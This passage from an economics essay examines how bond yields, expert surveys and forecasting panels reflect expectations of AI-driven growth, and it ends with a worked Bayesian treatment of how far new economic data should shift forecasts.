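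*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, by the bond manager PIMCO, found a similar pattern in the real interest rate for the five-year period that starts five years in the future. This rate had risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, but it fell by about one point in total on 43 days with major model releases and rose by two points on all other days. AI releases therefore can't explain the overall rise, unless investors learned the growth-raising news about AI on other days.

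### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The two possible explanations under the Ramsey rule are that, after each release, investors expected slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming a smoothing factor of two. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of normal growth. Alternatively, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have had to fall by 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi find both results surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

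The gains from AI may go to people who own shares, while the people who price safe bonds expect to lose out. A clerk who fears for her job saves more, even if the economy is about to boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model of this by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the real rate on safe assets falls close to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 per cent. If this is right, a low real rate is not evidence against explosive growth.

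Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of models that only their developers can run, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely.

The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests a more optimistic explanation: AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain. Their savings would push interest rates down even if everyone expected to be better off. However, if new wealth from shares were the main cause, share prices should also have jumped around AI model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the AI chip maker Nvidia.

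A third explanation, which Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make US debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases. Yields on company bonds also fell. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between company and Treasury yields would probably have widened around encouraging releases, but it did not.

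None of these reasons explains why disappointing releases didn't raise yields. Perhaps those releases weren't really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 points around the 17 encouraging releases and by 0.5 points even around the other 13.

### Deficits and the AI build-out

The main objection to reading the 2026 rise as a forecast of growth is that heavy borrowing by governments and companies could also explain it. Inflation-adjusted yields are at their highest in more than a decade across major economies, and *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links this to bond sales by both. 金融界 reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. At that pace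 they would borrow about $350 billion in 2026, less than a fifth of the expected US budget deficit of $1.9 trillion. The $350 billion leaves out much of the borrowing for leased data centres.

The economist Robin Brooks mainly blames the deficit for higher yields. He bases this on national saving and investment data in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026). In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he argues that a fall in AI shares in early November was a natural experiment. If the AI build-out had been raising yields, they should have dropped as investors worried about limits on new data centres, but they barely moved.

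Something closer to the opposite had happened three weeks earlier, when the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day during an AI scare, even though inflation figures were higher than expected, according to *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026). Neither episode is strong evidence by itself, because many things affect yields in any given week.

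Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it raises growth expectations, and consider inflation and deficits the main causes (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). If the same fraction applied to the ten-year real yield, AI would account for about 0.2 of the 1.05 percentage points it rose over the year. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank also thinks investors may expect an AI-driven productivity boom (Yasmin, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, 2026). Such a boom would be compatible with AI spreading gradually through the economy.

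Weaker investment elsewhere in the economy can offset some of the upward pressure that AI investment puts on interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that weaker housing investment was offsetting the pressure from data centres in August.

Deficits and heavy investment both push real interest rates up. Deficits therefore make a high rate hard to interpret, but a low rate is still just as hard to reconcile with expectations of explosive growth. If deficits and investment account for part of the 2.90 per cent yield, even less of it can come from investors who expect to be much richer.

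### Uncertainty and new goods

Uncertainty weakens that inference, because people also save in case things go badly. Suppose a translator thinks AI is equally likely to double her income or halve it over ten years. On average her income rises by 25 per cent, so under the Ramsey rule she would require a real return of about 3 per cent a year to save. But a saved dollar would be worth twice as much to her as a dollar today if her income halved, and half as much if it doubled. On average it would be worth 1.25 times as much, so she would keep saving even at a real return of about minus 1 per cent a year.

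Andrews and Farboodi estimate that changes in uncertainty explain little of the fall in yields around releases. But their model has only one representative household, so the estimate could miss the fears of people like the translator.

People might also save more if AI produced things they could not buy before. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of the same ones. A person who could buy four times as many restaurant meals would soon have little use for extra money, but a new treatment that added ten healthy years to her life would be worth saving for. In some models where growth brings a wider variety of goods, real rates stay flat or fall as growth speeds up.

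### Can investors bet on explosive growth?

A person who expects explosive growth in 2035 might seem to have no reason to trade on it now. Few investment funds can wait nine years to be proved right, and many pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to match what they owe, whatever they think of AI. People with more money also affect prices more, so a few thousand AI researchers who expect explosive growth may have little effect.

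But an investor can profit long before growth arrives, as soon as other investors come to expect it. If the real yield on a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 3 to 6 per cent, its price falls by a quarter. Someone who had borrowed the bond and sold it could then buy it back more cheaply. The risk is that yields fall first and the investor has to close the bet at a loss. Betting on extinction is harder still, because the investor has to collect the profit early enough to spend it beforehand.

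Chow and colleagues acknowledged in an online post in January 2023 that markets might be wrong. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Anyone who believed the second could have bet on higher rates. Rates did rise, but deficits could have been the reason.

In March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* still discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not show up in interest rates. The studies of model releases suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they could react to every new model and still misjudge how far the technology will advance.

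## What forecasters expect and how they update

Bond yields are only an indirect measure of what investors expect, because deficits and fears about jobs also affect them. Surveys measure expectations directly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

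Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
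- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how many firms use it. On average, economists gave a probability of 38.6 per cent to slow progress, 47.4 per cent to moderate progress and 14 per cent to rapid progress.

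### Capable machines, ordinary growth

Respondents then forecast the US economy overall and under each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median forecasts for yearly GDP growth, overall and under the rapid-progress scenario. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th-percentile to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| | Chance of rapid progress (%) | Growth 2025–29, overall (%) | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
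|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0 | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 (0.4–5.0) | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 16.1 | 2.5 (1.2–4.4) | 3.7 (2.2–6.5) | 3.0 (1.2–5.3) | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6 | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.5 (1.0–5.0) | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 18.1 | 2.4 (1.0–3.9) | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 2.8 (1.0–5.0) | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

Even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. The United States last grew faster than that over a whole decade in 1992–2001. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth.

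The forecasts are averages over five years, which makes a sudden rise in growth look smaller. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent in the last year but averages only about 8 per cent over 2025–29. That average is still well above the top of the economists' range.

Economists are also more optimistic than most official forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent for 2025–29 with nine others. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, and the White House budget office's was 2.8 per cent. For the late 2040s, the only two other forecasts available were 1.3 and 1.6 per cent.

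The economists' median forecasts for other indicators show larger changes:

| Measure (%) | Starting value | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Labour share | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
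| Unemployment | – | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4 | 10.1 | 24.2 | 40.0 | 62.0 |

TFP growth of 2.0 to 2.5 per cent would fall within the range Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed as a threshold for transformative AI. The economists therefore expect rapid progress to have a large effect on productivity, but they expect a smaller workforce to hold back total output. The unemployment rate would barely reflect the fall in employment, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. By 2050, about 10 million fewer people would be in the labour force with rapid progress than with slow progress. The range for the share of adults working or looking for work is wide, from 45.5 to 61 per cent.

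The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports why economists expect so little extra growth. Many pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific discoveries before 2030.

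The economists may have relied too much on the past, partly because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group that Karger and colleagues had recruited for their fame. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

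### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham compared forecasts in 2025 and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, people who expect explosive growth mostly expect more capable machines than sceptics do. If he is right, the two sides' forecasts should converge as AI models improve.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, then treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. The total variance has four parts:

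| Source of variance (% of total) | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement between economists about that outcome | 16.1 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between economists about which will happen | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

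Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist being very unsure what will happen, not from disagreement between economists. About 98 per cent of their disagreement about growth concerns what the economy would do in a given scenario, and only 2 per cent concerns how fast AI will improve.

That result depends on how little extra growth the economists expect. The last row of the table is roughly:

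disagreement about AI progress = (difference in growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities

A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the overall growth forecasts of an economist at 6.7 per cent and one at 20 per cent differ by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth from 2.5 to 15 per cent, their forecasts would differ by 1.7 points. The more people expect rapid progress to raise growth, the more their disagreement about its probability affects their forecasts.

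The method can produce the opposite result, as an invented example from Karger and colleagues shows. Two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 per cent if AI progress is rapid, and about 2 per cent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent, so their disagreement about AI progress matters more than three times as much as their disagreement about its effects.

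About two thirds of the economists' disagreement about growth in 2025–29 also arises in the scenario of slow or moderate progress. Some of that disagreement must be about immigration, trade or government policy, which would divide economists even without AI. Combining slow and moderate progress also hides any disagreement about which of the two is more likely, although that probably accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total variance.

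Respondents may also have imagined different AI systems when they read the same description, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. But judging by the written answers, most of those who departed from the description seem to have assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it specified.

Cunningham's explanation still fits some published forecasts. Acemoglu's low estimate, for example, assumes much less capable AI than models of explosive growth do. But the explanation doesn't fit Moll and Imas's forecast in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way and will continue, yet they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline.

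### Published forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. The table combines some of these with forecasts from Moll and Imas, Karger and colleagues, and the economist Gad Levanon, whose view EconoTimes reports in *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Aschenbrenner wrote the essay "Situational Awareness".

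| Forecaster | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | GDP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 0.07 | – |
| OECD, for countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | – |
| Gad Levanon, to 2031 without a recession | – | 3–4 |
| Ben Moll and Alex Imas | – | 4–5 |
| Dario Amodei | – | 10–15 |
| Anton Korinek, highest scenario | – | 18 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | – | 30 or more |

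Many of these numbers describe what could happen under assumptions that the forecasters may not consider likely. The numbers also cover different things. For instance, Acemoglu's is for TFP and the OECD's is for labour productivity.

Comparing forecasts in different units can distort the gap between them. AI Frontiers describes Acemoglu's and Korinek's projections as 25-fold apart, but this compares a gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years with growth of 18 per cent in one year. Acemoglu's projection works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, Korinek's scenario adds 16 points a year, more than 200 times as much.

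Vague predictions are even harder to compare. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they interpret as growth of 100 per cent a year. But the phrase could also mean that the economy doubles twice in the decade, which would take growth of only 15 per cent a year. Anthropic's Jack Clark said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Reaching that level from about $33 trillion in late 2026 would take growth of about 7.5 per cent a year for four years. If Clark's figure includes inflation, real growth would be closer to 5 per cent, about what Moll and Imas expect.

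AI Frontiers traces the differences between forecasts to three questions that data could help answer. The first is whether AI can do work with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. If it can, pay differences between occupations should shrink faster than retraining could explain. The second is whether regulation and liability will keep AI out of sectors such as health care, which adoption surveys should show. The third is whether AI can produce new ideas by itself. If it can, research output should start to grow with computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

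### How forecasts changed in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In February 2026 it repeated part of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist put the probability of rapid progress at 20 per cent, up from 10 per cent in the original survey (where the average was 14 per cent). But the median forecast for growth in 2025–29 was 2.5 per cent in both surveys. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, doubling its probability from 10 to 20 per cent should raise the overall forecast by 0.1 percentage points.

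Different economists answered the two surveys, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) provides better evidence because it follows the same people. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

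In the spring survey, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would be at level 9 or 10 by 2040, which would make it at least as important as agriculture. This is hard to reconcile with growth forecasts of 2 or 3 per cent. Perhaps the experts expect most of the economic effects after 2040, or effects on society that GDP doesn't measure.

The same survey included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the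 experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 40 per cent (half of 80) by 2050.

Panel members also forecast how long a software task AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's new growth forecasts from June and July. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050 and sees a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10 per cent. In February, LEAP experts gave rapid progress a 20 per cent probability, so the chance of both rapid progress and growth of at least 10 per cent is about 2 per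 cent. The overall chance of such growth should be somewhat higher, since rapid progress could also come after 2030.

These probabilities depend partly on how the questions are worded. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that one question had asked people to predict the panel's verdict. Someone might expect a fifth of the panel to call progress rapid without believing that rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The survey by Karger and colleagues also offered only three descriptions of progress, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow one described still had to choose it.

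Other forecasters changed their views in similar ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named people who publish estimates of when AGI will arrive. Most moved their dates earlier during 2023–24 and later during 2025, and everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to include AI revenue and evidence on how much AI speeds up work. Its predicted dates became only slightly earlier.

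Macroeconomists surveyed in December most often predicted that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). They considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause.

### What one year of growth can show

Forecasters need a rule for how far new data should change their minds. Bayes' theorem provides one:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

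The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Even an observation that looks dramatic should not change a forecaster's confidence in the hypothesis if its ratio is one.

Take an economist who gives rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance, so the odds are 14 to 86, or 0.163. Suppose that GDP grows by 3.5 per cent a year on average with rapid progress and by 2.5 per cent otherwise. Growth in any single year typically differs from the average by 1.5 points because of oil prices, interest rates and other disturbances. If these deviations follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is:

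likelihood ratio = exp[((observed − 2.5)² − (observed − 3.5)²) ÷ (2 × 1.5²)]

Then the economy grows by 4 per cent:

1. The observation is 1.5 points above the ordinary average and 0.5 points above the average for rapid progress.
2. The likelihood ratio is exp[(2.25 − 0.25) ÷ 4.5], or about 1.56.
3. The new odds are 0.163 × 1.56, or about 0.25, which is a probability of 20 per cent.

A year of growth high enough to make headlines would raise the economist's probability of rapid progress only from 14 to about 20 per cent. A year of 1 per cent growth would lower it to about 6 per cent. If growth were 3.5 per cent every year, and each year counted as independent evidence, the economist would need nine years of data to consider rapid progress more likely than not.

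Growth is a weak test because the two averages are close together compared with the normal variation. The share of work hours assisted by generative AI would be a better test. The economists forecast that it will be about 24 per cent in 2030 with rapid progress and roughly 11 per cent otherwise. If a survey with a typical error of four points found a share of about 20 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 7.6, and the probability of rapid progress would rise from 14 to 55 per cent. This would be evidence that AI had become very capable, but not that it had transformed the economy.

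The ratio also has to account for all other possible causes of the observation. The economists in the survey expected a labour share of 54.3 per cent in 2030, or 52.0 per cent with rapid AI progress. The share was already 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which is closer to the rapid-progress forecast. However, statistical revisions and the jump in prices in 2026 can explain much of the fall, and both could have happened at any pace of AI progress. The correct ratio is therefore much closer to one than the two forecasts alone imply.

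### When a normal year rules out too much

Suppose someone gives a 14 per cent chance that AI makes the economy grow by 15 per cent a year, and growth turns out to be 2.5 per cent. With the same typical deviation of 1.5 points, growth is more than eight deviations below the prediction. The likelihood ratio is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the probability falls to practically zero.

Such certainty is unreasonable, because nobody knows how much growth would vary during an explosion. If the typical deviation on the fast path were five percentage points, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.013 and the probability would fall to 0.2 per cent. That result is still decisive, but only against the claim that 15 per cent growth should already have started.

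Most people who predict explosive growth expect it later. If the 14 per cent probability is spread evenly across start dates in the next ten years, a normal first year rules out one date in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, and the probability falls only to about 13 per cent. After five normal years it would be about 8 per cent. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against a prediction for 2026 but weak evidence against one for the 2030s. Predictions without a date deserve distrust because no amount of normal growth would lower their probability.

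### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent observations. Economic indicators are rarely independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the same evidence more than once.

Suppose output growth, labour productivity growth and TFP growth are all high in the same year, and each by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1.56. Multiplying them gives 3.8, which would raise the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 38 per cent. But all three depend on the same estimate of GDP, so if statisticians overestimated output by 1 per cent, all three would be too high.

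For indicators that are equally informative and equally correlated, we can calculate how many independent observations they are worth:

effective number = number of indicators ÷ (1 + (number − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.8, the three indicators provide only as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones, and the probability rises to 21 per cent instead of 38. The error from treating correlated indicators as independent grows quickly as the list gets longer. The Stanford tracker has twelve indicators. If each had a ratio of 1.56 and all were independent, together they would raise the probability to 97 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they would raise it to only 27 per cent.

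Indicators can remain correlated even after we assume a particular path, often because they share a cause, and this is the correlation that matters. A boom in data-centre construction can raise investment, electricity generation and interest rates at the same time, whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful. A forecaster should treat these three readings as roughly one piece of evidence. If hospitals and insurers then began to produce more with fewer staff, that would be much closer to a second piece of evidence.

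Forecasters' opinions overlap in the same way. Everyone who brought their AGI date forward in early 2026 had seen the same new models, and many had probably read one another's arguments. Ten experts reacting to one model release therefore provide far less evidence than ten independent observations. Forecasters also shouldn't extrapolate from the direction of recent revisions, because if they expect next month's news to raise their estimates, they already have a reason to raise them today.
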